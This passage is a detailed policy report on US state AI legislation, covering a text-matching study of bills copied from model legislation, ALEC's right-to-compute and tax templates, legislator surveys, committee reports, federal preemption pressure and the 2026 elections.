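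Pham and colleagues tried this by comparing their 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with Workday's draft and two other model bills. One was the Online Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released in December 2023. The other was the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, which the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) finished in August 2024. ALEC is a membership organization of state legislators and companies that favors free markets and limited government.

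### How the matching works

Software divided every text into sentences, and the researchers ignored those with fewer than ten words. A program then scored each sentence of a model bill from 0 to 100% for how closely it matched text in a legislature's bill. The researchers called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more. Ten matches are much less likely than one to result from chance overlap in stock wording.

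The scoring program comes from RapidFuzz, a software library. It counts the characters that somebody would have to delete or insert to turn one sentence into the other, and divides by the total length of both. Take an invented pair:

- Model: "A deployer shall notify each applicant before using any automated decision tool."
- Bill: "A deployer shall inform each applicant before using any automated decision tool."

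Each sentence has 80 characters, counting spaces and the period. The shortest way to turn "notify" into "inform" keeps two letters, deletes four and inserts four. That makes 8 edits for 160 characters:

1 − 8/160 = 0.95, or 95%

When one sentence is longer than the other, the program compares the shorter one with the best-matching stretch of the longer one. A sentence copied with an exception added at the end therefore still gets a high score. A pair of this length can also differ by 32 edits and still reach 80%, which is enough to replace two or three words.

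The test misses a borrowed idea when a legislator's staff write it entirely in their own words. "Employers have to tell candidates when software will help to decide who is hired" would impose much the same duty, but it would fall short of 80%.

The score also weights every letter equally, regardless of a word's legal effect. Replacing "controlling" with "substantial" in an 80-character sentence takes 16 edits, so the score is still 90%. But that one word separates Workday's test from the much broader one in Colorado's 2024 law, so two bills can match closely and regulate quite different sets of employers.

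### What the comparison found

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where the matching bills were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

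There are 25 matches, or 1.4% of the sample. The number of distinct bills may be lower, because one bill could match two models. Without Congress, there are 20 matches among 1,564 state bills, or 1.3%.

The closest match the researchers describe is a federal bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. It follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence but omits the part on data security. The ACLU had endorsed the bill.

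The score measures how similar two texts are, not which was copied from the other, and some of the 25 were probably not copies of the model. The Lawyers' Committee published its text in December 2023, so the four bills from that year probably came first. Pham and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with Workday's three matches from 2023, since those bills may have shaped Workday's draft. ALEC modeled its act on Utah's SB 149 of 2024, so its match in Utah may well be the original.

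The matches with Workday's draft fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed. Another possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that sponsors in 2025 could copy Colorado's signed law instead of a company's confidential draft.

Still, 1.4% is almost certainly too low an estimate of all copying. The researchers tested only three model texts, and none covered deepfakes, though synthetic content was the largest category of state bills. For the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, they kept only the passages around AI terms, on average 23% of the text. They also used the latest version of each bill, so they would have missed any copied wording that a committee had removed.

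The program's ten-sentence threshold excluded Connecticut's SB 2, which The Record's reporters had matched with Workday's draft. But the program found an Oklahoma bill, HB 3835, that was not among the six the reporters had identified.

The largest gap is that nobody compared the bills with one another. Checking every pair of the 1,804 bills would take about 1.6 million comparisons, while checking each bill against three models takes about 5,400. The sample also ends before the chatbot template and California's SB 53 appeared, so it misses the two clearest cases of states sharing text.

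### An older search, on every subject

In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, published a two-year investigation with USA Today and The Arizona Republic. The newspapers compared nearly a million bills on all subjects with known model bills. They found that at least 10,000 bills introduced over eight years were almost entirely copied, and more than 2,100 of those became law. Mississippi had the most, according to *Investigation finds special interests wrote at least 10,000 bills* (2019).

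About 1% of all bills were near-copies of a known model bill. Pham and colleagues found 1.4% among AI bills, using only three model bills for comparison. The newspapers set a stricter standard, so these figures don't show that AI bills contain more copying, but they make it unlikely that AI bills contain much less.

About 21% of the copied bills passed, compared with 12% of AI bills in 2025 by MultiState's count. Bills based on ALEC's models passed at about the same rate as the copied bills, with nearly 2,900 introduced from 2010 to 2018 and more than 600 becoming law, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The higher rates don't prove that templates help bills pass, since the AI bills came years later and concern a single subject. The groups that write templates also often lobby for them, and some choose text that has already passed somewhere.

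In a second search, the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly 1.2 million bills with bills from other states, so companion bills in the same legislature did not count as copies. At least 47,000, or about 4%, shared significant amounts of text with a bill from another state. That is four times the share that the newspapers found by starting from known model bills. A similar search of AI bills might also quadruple the 1.4%, though the two searches used different collections and rules.

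Those figures describe legislatures before the AI boom, and the Center for Public Integrity closed in 2025, but one of its findings still bears on AI bills. A specialist at the National Conference of State Legislatures told the Center that more than half of the states kept their drafting files confidential. Those files often contain the emails that show who supplied a text. Illinois, which has more matches with Workday's draft than any other state, was one of those states, so outsiders have little way to find out where its sponsors got the wording.

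### Who writes the templates, and what they fear

A legislator who introduces a model bill also adopts its author's view of the danger. Public Citizen sees the danger as deception and sexual abuse by deepfake, and the Lawyers' Committee sees it as discrimination by software. Workday also wanted rules on discrimination, but it sells the software and wanted rules it could accept.

ALEC sees regulation itself as the main danger. Its position matters because, by its own count, it has more than 2,000 legislators as members. Morabito (2026), in *State AI Policy Toolkit*, warns that licensing, mandatory audits and rules on "consequential decisions" would burden software companies and keep new firms out of the market. The toolkit advises legislators to rely on facts instead of "hypothetical fears or science-fiction narratives" and offers seven model policies for them to introduce.

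The most ambitious is the Right to Compute Act, which began in Montana. Daniel Zolnikov introduced SB 212 there in January 2025, and the governor signed it on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the private ownership and lawful use of "computational resources", a term that takes in hardware, software, algorithms and networks. Any restriction has to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act lists four such interests, though others could qualify:

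- risk management policies where AI controls critical infrastructure;
- conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- harm from people who knowingly distribute deepfakes;
- nuisances from data centers.

This is close to the test that Hawaii's election deepfake law failed. Montana extended it from rules about speech to rules about computers.

ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* repeats most of Montana's text word for word. An article on the R Street Institute's site, *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, calls the two "essentially identical", but ALEC left out the one duty that Montana put on companies. Montana requires a deployer that lets AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, while ALEC's version would only permit a state to require one.

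ALEC's model bill keeps Montana's preamble, including a clause about industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety". A legislator who introduces the model bill therefore puts on record a concern that is hard to reconcile with the toolkit's advice about hypothetical fears. For this reason, the exact wording of a copied bill is poor evidence of what its sponsor thinks.

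Zolnikov's original version of the Montana bill required a way to shut down AI that controlled critical infrastructure, but the legislature replaced this with a weaker requirement for a written policy before passing the bill. *Right to Compute moves forward in other states*, from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, lists a shutdown mechanism among the law's requirements, but the enacted text contains none.

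Other states have been slower to pass right-to-compute bills than to introduce them. New Hampshire's HB 1124 builds on ALEC's model, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*. NetChoice, the internet companies' trade association, testified for it in January 2026 (*New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*, 2026). The bill reached the state Senate but ended in "interim study" and did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). An Idaho measure had already stalled in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Ohio's bill carried over from 2025 and had four committee hearings, and South Carolina legislators introduced one in January. Ohio's bill keeps the rule on critical infrastructure, so it follows Montana more closely than ALEC, judging by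 State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained*.

Such an act may do little to restrain a legislature, because a later legislature can pass a strict AI law anyway and declare in the findings that it meets the test. Cities and state agencies could not avoid the test so easily, so the act would affect them most. Some New Hampshire legislators wanted to put the right in the state constitution, which would bind the legislature too.

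A second ALEC model would prohibit taxes aimed at AI. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, drafted it, and ALEC's legislators and private-sector members voted to adopt it in July 2025, according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025). The model forbids five things:

- taxing the computing power that trains or runs AI;
- taxing AI services because customers reach them remotely, unless the tax covers all software;
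- adding a charge to AI subscriptions that similar software does not pay;
- taxing income from AI differently from other income;
- treating AI as a telecommunications service, unless similar software gets the same treatment.

The toolkit's example of the problem is a 2023 New York bill that would have put a surcharge on companies that replace workers with machines or software. That bill did not pass, and neither did the job-loss taxes proposed in New York and Mississippi in 2026. Much like the sponsors of the frontier laws, ALEC is guarding against a risk that has not yet happened.

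The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, which Pham and colleagues tested, would create an advisory office under the attorney general. The office would list the state's existing powers over AI and run a "learning laboratory", where companies could get temporary relief from some regulations while testing a product under state supervision. This is usually called a regulatory sandbox.

ALEC took the idea from Utah, whose experience complicates the case for it as a way to avoid regulation. Utah's office chose AI and mental health as its first subject, and its recommendations inspired HB 452, which regulated mental health chatbots. Morabito counts this as a success because the state studied the problem before writing narrow rules.

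ALEC's other model policies address harms that its members accept AI causes. Two extend existing criminal law to sexual deepfakes of adults and children. A third would confirm that unlawful discrimination remains unlawful when somebody uses AI to commit it, without adding a duty to test the software. A 2023 resolution supports enforcing existing law. ALEC and Public Citizen disagree about most regulation of business, but both offer legislators a bill on sexual deepfakes, which helps explain why nearly every state has such a law. ALEC deserves little credit for the spread, though, because Virginia acted in 2019 and ALEC's members approved their model bills in 2023.

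ALEC has since moved a little toward regulation. At its 2026 annual meeting, it adopted a model policy on AI in mental health with a transparency requirement, a liability standard and privacy protections. It also adopted a statement opposing bans and moratoria on data centers but supporting a requirement that large users pay the costs they cause, which is roughly what Oklahoma's law does. Sponsors can now find ALEC text on several concerns that the organization would once have left to the market.

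Legislators also have networks that no company or campaign group runs. James Maroney's working group was one. Another is the Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers that drafts model laws for states to adopt. Personal contact seems to matter as much as the text. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist then at Columbia University, told the Center for Public Integrity that ALEC approaches legislators when they are first elected and builds lasting relationships with them. He also found that less experienced legislators are more likely to use copied bills.

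### What copying says about belief

Policy diffusion is political scientists' term for the spread of a policy from one government to others. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, describe an old and flattering account of it, in which states act as laboratories, trying laws that other states copy if they work. They also list less flattering mechanisms from earlier research, including imitation, coercion and socialization, in which officials who deal with one another come to share ideas.

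The laboratory account fits AI laws badly. New York's governor chose California's SB 53 as the model in December 2025, a month before that law's main duties began, so nobody could yet have known whether it worked. Legislators in other states were copying California's judgment, which rested on a report from a panel of experts. That can be sensible for a part-time legislator with few staff and no technical training. The copied law is evidence that the legislator takes the risk seriously enough to trust the experts, but it adds no independent opinion about how large the risk is.

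Other copying mostly saves work. A sponsor who already worries about chatbots can find a finished bill and introduce it within days. The worry is the sponsor's own, but the details come from the template's author. For example, three of the chatbot bills share a ban on unpredictable rewards, which shows how the template's author thought chatbots hook children. The sponsors may have had only a general sense that something was wrong.

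A bill that comes from lobbying is the weakest evidence of what its sponsor believes. Joe Haveman, a Michigan Republican who worked with a lobbyist on a bill to protect one company from asbestos claims, said in the 2019 investigation, "It really had nothing to do with my passion for anything." AI bills could also start with a lobbyist, and readers could not tell from the text alone.

Legislators' later changes are more informative. Georgia's senators dropped the exemption for built-in chatbots and Hawaii's legislators replaced the template's definition, so somebody in each state had read the bill and disagreed with part of it. Idaho's bill kept all three disputed clauses, which could mean that its legislators agreed with them or that few noticed. A tracker counts these bills equally.

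Sponsors often don't know where their text came from. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills in 2019. Half knew they had sponsored model legislation, and 20 did not know the source or said they had written at least part of the bill themselves. "This is how all laws are written," said Allison Anderman, a lawyer at a gun-control group that promotes model bills.

Co-sponsors may know even less. Members of Pennsylvania's House recruit them with a short memo that leaves out the bill's text and its author. Thomas Murt, a Republican member, had signed on to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator in the database. He was the main sponsor of only one, a ban on smoking at work. After reading about two of the others, he said he would reconsider his support.

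## What legislators say about AI risk

Legislators have also talked about AI more directly than their bills do, in surveys, committee reports, hearings and letters to Congress.

### Surveys

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). They got replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%.

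When asked to choose between two statements, 73% of legislators (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans) chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. The alternative was that AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and those risks would not be too hard to deal with. About two thirds thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait. Neither result differed significantly between the parties.

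The parties agreed much less about what to do. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. They also differed over some uses of AI but not others:

| Use of AI | Democrats who thought the risks outweighed the benefits | Republicans who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Personalized recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% |
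| Police use | 51% | 18% |
| Automation of labor | 30% | 18% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so the smaller gaps mean little. People who reply to an emailed survey on AI probably care more about it than their colleagues do. Nobody from California or Texas took part, and those states have passed many of the laws that regulate AI companies.

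Newer polling is limited. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March poll of the Ohio General Assembly, which 40 members answered. Only 10% saw AI mainly as a threat to jobs, and 3% thought people should avoid it. Thirty-eight percent were undecided about whether government should use AI more, and 39% about whether students should use it for schoolwork.

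The Ohio percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans. If that was the group, 11 Democrats wanted the federal government to regulate AI and one wanted the states to. Ten Republicans wanted the states to regulate it and seven wanted the federal government to. An Ohio Democrat who files an AI bill may therefore see it as second best to federal regulation.

Two older surveys covered local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT's release in between is the obvious explanation, though the researchers could not rule out others.

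Most of these officials expected AI to bring more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) by 2050, and 63% expected it to worsen mental health. Surveillance was the most widely expected harm, but state AI laws seem to address it much less than deepfakes. As in the survey of state legislators, Democrats and Republicans expected fairly similar harms but disagreed about regulation. Republican legislators may therefore be as worried about AI as Democratic ones, even where they pass fewer AI laws.

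### What the committees wrote

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had asked a committee or task force to study AI before legislating. Eighteen of them had published a report: Arkansas, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, Kentucky, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Oregon, South Dakota, Texas, Vermont, Washington and Wisconsin. The reports run from 5 to 100 pages, and most date from 2024.

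The researchers chose nine areas, such as health, education and government services, and scored every report twice in each, once for benefits and once for risks. A report got 0 if the committee did not raise the topic, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion, meaning a whole section or at least a definition, several examples or recommendations. With 18 reports, an area could score at most 36 for benefits and 36 for risks.

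Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, or 83% and 58% of the maximum score. These percentages are not shares of states. Health scored 23 for benefits and 17 for risks. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture. Benefits outscored risks so consistently across states and areas that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

There are three reasons to discount that result somewhat. Eleven of the committees wanted to help their state's economy and ten wanted to improve government services, so finding uses for AI was part of their job. The committees also tended to discuss risks such as bias in general rather than in a particular area, and scoring by area probably misses some of that discussion. Finally, legislators did not write all the reports. California's came from a governor's executive order, and Wisconsin's came from a governor's task force on the workforce.

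Industry was also well represented among the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, with 19 from companies and three from civic groups.

A second comparison shows more about which risks the committees had in mind. The researchers calculated the share of reports that mentioned each of 24 kinds of risk and compared these shares with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalog built from 65 research documents.

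| Risk | Committee reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 50% | 51% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Increased inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
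| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 0% | 48% |

(Migineishvili and colleagues also give 13% for mass harm in their text, but 16% fits three reports out of 18.)

The research documents are an imperfect basis for comparison, because the repository's compilers chose them for classifying AI risks, while a committee also had to cover schools and farming. The ranking of risks within the committee reports is still useful. The committees' concerns match the bills introduced much better than the laws passed. Discrimination ranks first in the reports, but every broad discrimination bill of 2025 failed, while three of the few bills about mass harm became law even though it ranks near the bottom.

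### Stories and fact sheets

Hearings on deepfake and chatbot bills often include a family's story. In late 2021, shortly before the survey, Schiff and Schiff (2024) tested whether stories work better on legislators than facts do. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they sent each of about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI.

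Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control group got only background on the think tank. Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar.

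Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control group, and expert information raised it by about as much. Legislators in both parties engaged as much with emails about social and ethical effects as with emails about the economy and world politics.

The experiment suggests that legislators will look at either a story or facts, at least when they know little about a subject. It doesn't support the idea that stories work better. That fits the frontier laws, which passed without any victims' stories. The 30% increase may also amount to few people, since mass emails usually get few clicks, and a legislator who clicks may not vote for a bill. A father's testimony in a committee room may affect legislators in a way that a paragraph in an email does not.

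Stories did a little better in research on substance use. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomized trials of fact sheets sent to federal and state policymakers who had already taken up the issue. Perhaps stories help more with people who already know the facts, though the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

### Hearings, vetoes and letters

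The harm that sponsors cite can change during debate. In 2019 Idaho legislators debated a bill on pretrial risk assessment, software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, according to Jacobson and colleagues. One opponent denied that the bias existed, and a defense lawyers' representative called the problem theoretical compared with the unfairness of cash bail. The sponsor, Representative Chaney, a Republican, then objected to the software's secrecy instead, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free from bias and passed the rest of the bill unanimously.

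The bill's most active supporter was the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurance companies. Its director played a central role in drafting the bill. The software makes it easier for judges to release people without bail, which takes business from those companies, so bias and secrecy may not have been their main concerns.

In Illinois and Colorado, AI bills drew less Republican support when they focused more on race. A 2019 Illinois bill requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews passed with support from both parties. When legislators added a requirement two years later that some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity, a block of Republicans voted no. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' algorithms, which supporters presented as a law against racial discrimination, passed on a party-line vote. A facial recognition bill the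 next year raised discrimination as one concern among several, and some Republicans who had opposed the 2021 law supported it.

A bill about transparency may come from a sponsor who is worried about discrimination and needs Republican votes. Anyone who sorts bills by their stated subject will therefore undercount the legislators who are worried about discrimination.

Governors' veto messages have a different weakness as evidence, because governors mostly use them to object to the proposed remedy. Newsom did so on AB 1064, Hobbs on Arizona's chatbot bill and Youngkin on Virginia's discrimination bill, and none of them implied that the harm was imaginary.

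Legislators have named harms more plainly in their letters to Congress opposing preemption. In June 2025, 260 legislators from all 50 states, split almost evenly between the parties, signed one (MacKenzie, *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*). In the news site StateScoop's summary, the harms they named included deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and job displacement. That November, 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and an independent signed another (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*; the party counts add up to 280, not 290). The second letter repeated the first's passage on young people online, older people and scams, and workers and creators, with only some of the words changed.

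In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a third letter opposing a proposed moratorium on AI regulation (Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). They cited harms to "children, workers, artists and creators, families, and consumers" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation assembled the June 2025 and June 2026 letters, and 51 of the 2026 signers had also signed the earlier one, as StateScoop reported. The letters therefore have much the same problem as copied bills. Fewer than 4% of state legislators signed any one letter, and the organizers had to choose harms that both parties would accept. Still, signers had to be willing to put their names to a letter about these particular harms.

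Children come up in all three letters and are also the main concern of the chatbot laws. Scams against older people get far less attention in the statutes, probably because fraud is already a crime. All three letters also mention workers, though few of the bills on job losses have passed. Attorneys general gave similar examples in November 2025, when 36 of them warned Congress about scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions, especially for children and seniors (National Association of Attorneys General [NAAG], 2025).

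Nobody in these passages mentions a catastrophe. That may be changing; in September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, 23 states warned Congress of risks to national security and infrastructure, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

### Attention, staff and lobbying

A skeptic may doubt that the number of bills is good evidence of what legislators believe about AI risk. Legislators file more bills on a subject when it is in the news, when they have staff to draft them, and when a lobbyist or campaign group gives them draft text. On this view, a rising count shows only that legislators are more active on AI.

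Legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022, or fewer than 40 a year, by the count that Jacobson and colleagues cite. MultiState counted 1,208 in 2025. The two counts use different rules, but that hardly explains a thirtyfold increase. Concern about AI cannot have spread nearly that much, because 73% of the legislators who answered a 2021 survey were already concerned. Even if concerned legislators were more likely to respond and the true share was only a third, it could have tripled at most. Legislators may worry more intensely than they did, but most of the increase in bills must come from something else.

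News and politics may shape what legislators say about AI risk. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, describes a study in which state legislators took their agendas from both their constituents and national politicians. Politically engaged partisans had more influence than other constituents. A legislator who follows these partisans is voicing their worries, whether or not the legislator shares them.

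In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, legislators in well-resourced legislatures engaged much more overall, but legislators in states without an AI law were significantly more likely to respond than those in states with one. A state with few AI bills may therefore have many legislators who are interested in AI but no staff to write the bills.

In North Carolina, capacity shapes what officials write into policy. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council. The earliest interviewees described making decisions with whatever knowledge, staff and time they had. The state already has rules that make its own AI systems visible to officials. Its framework also directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but gives those people no enforceable right. An inventory is easier to staff than an appeals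 process, so this difference doesn't show that officials care about inventories and not about the public.

The objection is weaker against comparisons between subjects in the same year. Sponsors everywhere had the same news and roughly the same staff for a bill on deepfakes as for one on discrimination, and the harms they wrote about are mostly ones that legislators also named to Congress or that committees raised in their reports. Lobbying can still skew the comparison, since only some subjects have a ready template. But legislators kept introducing the job bills and the failed discrimination bills despite business opposition, probably because they, or people they listen to, thought the harm was real.

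The objection also assumes that each legislator has a belief for the bills to reveal or hide, but many may not have one. More than half of the local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and more than a third of the Ohio members who answered in 2026 could not say whether their own government should use more of it.

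## How well past bills predict the next laws

Since 2024, bill counts have predicted fairly well what legislators would argue about the following year, but they have been a poor guide to what legislators would pass. Failed bills are therefore only a limited sign of laws to come, although a bill can fail one year and pass the next, as Scott Wiener's did in California.

### The forecasters' record

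Before the 2026 sessions, MultiState expected chatbots, especially companion and mental health chatbots, to be a major subject, and expected sponsors to present their bills as child safety measures. Brennen notes that New York University's Center on Technology Policy made nearly the same forecast. Both were right, as legislators filed more than 100 chatbot bills and the number of states with companion chatbot laws rose from two to twelve.

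This was a safe prediction because California and New York had just passed their laws, and two teenagers' deaths had made the danger easy to describe. Neither organization seems to have said how many bills would pass, so their predictions can't be scored more precisely. LexisNexis predicted that AI would stay the hottest topic in statehouses, which is probably true but hard to check.

MultiState's *State AI Policy*, a preview of the 2025 sessions, expected legislators who had been meeting with Connecticut's James Maroney to lead a multistate effort to regulate AI. That effort took place, but none of the broad AI discrimination bills of 2025 became law. The preview also reported that Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had threatened to veto Maroney's 2024 bill because he thought it would make Connecticut an outlier, hostile to startups. In late 2024, governors' willingness to sign such bills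 would have been a better predictor than the number of sponsors.

### Where the counts misled

Chatbots and surveillance pricing drew similar numbers of bills in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum listed 126 on chatbots, and MultiState counted over 100 related to pricing. About twelve of the chatbot bills became law, but only three pricing bills are certain to have become law.

The 2025 bills that University of Florida students sorted by theme show the same problem. Public-sector governance had the most bills and the most laws. Among the other four themes, those with more bills had fewer laws, from consumer protection (most bills, fewest laws) to biometrics and deepfakes (fewest bills, most laws).

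In every comparison, the theme with more bills had fewer counted laws. Even in the largest theme, New York legislators introduced 30 bills and few became law, according to AEI. But four themes in one year can't establish a rule, and the law counts are minimums.

Discrimination bills were numerous and failed, while frontier bills were few and became law in California, New York and Illinois. This contrast is the usual example of how bill volume can mislead, but it makes frontier bills look likelier to pass than they are. Early in 2026, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found them under consideration in at least a dozen states, including Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Only Illinois enacted a full law that year, and Connecticut enacted just the whistleblower protections. So about one state in twelve passed a full frontier law, compared with roughly three in ten for chatbot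 laws. The frontier laws matter because they all cover the same few developers, which a count of states or bills doesn't measure.

Early filings are no better at predicting new laws. By mid-January 2026, Missouri legislators had filed 26 AI bills and Florida's had filed 14, by LexisNexis' count, but neither state passed a companion chatbot law that year. Washington's had filed seven, and the state later passed laws on chatbots and on insurers' use of AI.

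### Federal pressure

Republicans in Congress tried to stop state AI laws before the White House did. In 2025 a group of Republican senators proposed a moratorium on these laws in a budget bill, but the Senate rejected the moratorium. By November they were circulating new language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that did not become law either.

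On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026, and threatened to withhold federal BEAD funding for broadband networks from states with such laws. The order meant to leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and data center infrastructure. MultiState's *Deck* (2025) pointed out that the order could not displace a state law without Congress.

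Little of this had happened a year later. The Commerce Department missed its deadline and, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, still had not published a list after the Justice Department joined the lawsuit in April. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported no sign that the White House had sued a state or withheld money. MultiState wrote in September that nobody had filed a lawsuit under the order.

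Those accounts understate what the Justice Department did. On 24 April it joined xAI's case against Colorado's 2024 act, objecting in particular to an exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination (Justice Department, 2026). Colorado replaced the act within three weeks. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. The exemption for child safety did not keep the department out of that case, perhaps because the ban protects adults too. The department has opposed two state laws in court, both in cases xAI had already started.

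The Federal Trade Commission instead asked in July for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The statement was still a proposal in late November.

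### Did the pressure work?

By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted at least one AI law that year, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. Brennen thinks federal pressure may be part of the reason.

The legislative calendar probably also accounts for three of the ten missing states, since Texas, Montana and Nevada all passed AI laws in 2025 but had no regular session in 2026. Of the 21 states without a 2026 law on 1 July, ten were still in session and four had no regular session. That leaves about seven that met and adjourned without passing an AI law. The states that did pass AI laws averaged 3.8 each, up from 3.1.

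If the threat of losing money had worked, states with more broadband money at stake should have been less likely to pass AI laws. In July, states without an AI law did have more at stake, an average of $920.9 million against $742.2 million for states with one. But the states without a law then included California, which gets a great deal of broadband money. Counting its September laws changes the averages to $873.7 million for states without AI laws and $779.6 million for states with them. (Brennen's article swaps these two figures, but only this order fits the earlier averages.) The remaining gap is in the direction the threat would predict, but it is only 12%, and moving one or two more large recipients could erase it.

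Party control explains even less. About 61% of states with Republican trifectas had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of states with Democratic ones. Republican states deferred to a Republican president far less than one might have expected.

These comparisons are seriously limited because the order reached every state on the same day, leaving no unaffected group to compare with. They also miss sponsors who narrowed a bill, or never filed it, because of the threat. Brennen suspects that the order steered legislators toward the subjects it exempted, but accepts that child safety and data centers would have drawn attention anyway. The number of data center laws hardly changed, with 28 by July against 27 a year before, so any steering there affected what the laws contained. The order can't explain why the broad discrimination bills failed in 2025, because they failed before Trump signed it.

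### The November elections

Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the AI industry, raised over $100 million for the 2026 elections. By September it had failed to defeat candidates who favored regulation, according to MultiState. In November it lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered, while committees that favor AI safety did well, as Hashim reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes, so the result is weak evidence of what voters want from AI policy. State legislators may still conclude from it that they can oppose the industry and win reelection.

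Democrats did far better in the midterms than the president's opponents usually do. *A high-stakes fight for state political power heats up* (Lieb, Bauer and Rankin, 2026) reports that voters in 46 states were choosing more than 6,100 legislators. It found that in midterms over the past half-century, the president's party has on average lost 7.9% of the lower-chamber seats it was defending. MultiState reports that more than 500 seats flipped and that Democrats won six new trifectas. If Republicans were defending a little over half of the seats, they lost about 15% of them, nearly twice the average.

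Democrats kept the governorship in Wisconsin and took both legislative chambers there and in New Hampshire. They also took the lower houses in Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina and Texas (Gooding, 2026, *How blue tsunami in state legislatures could impact national politics*).

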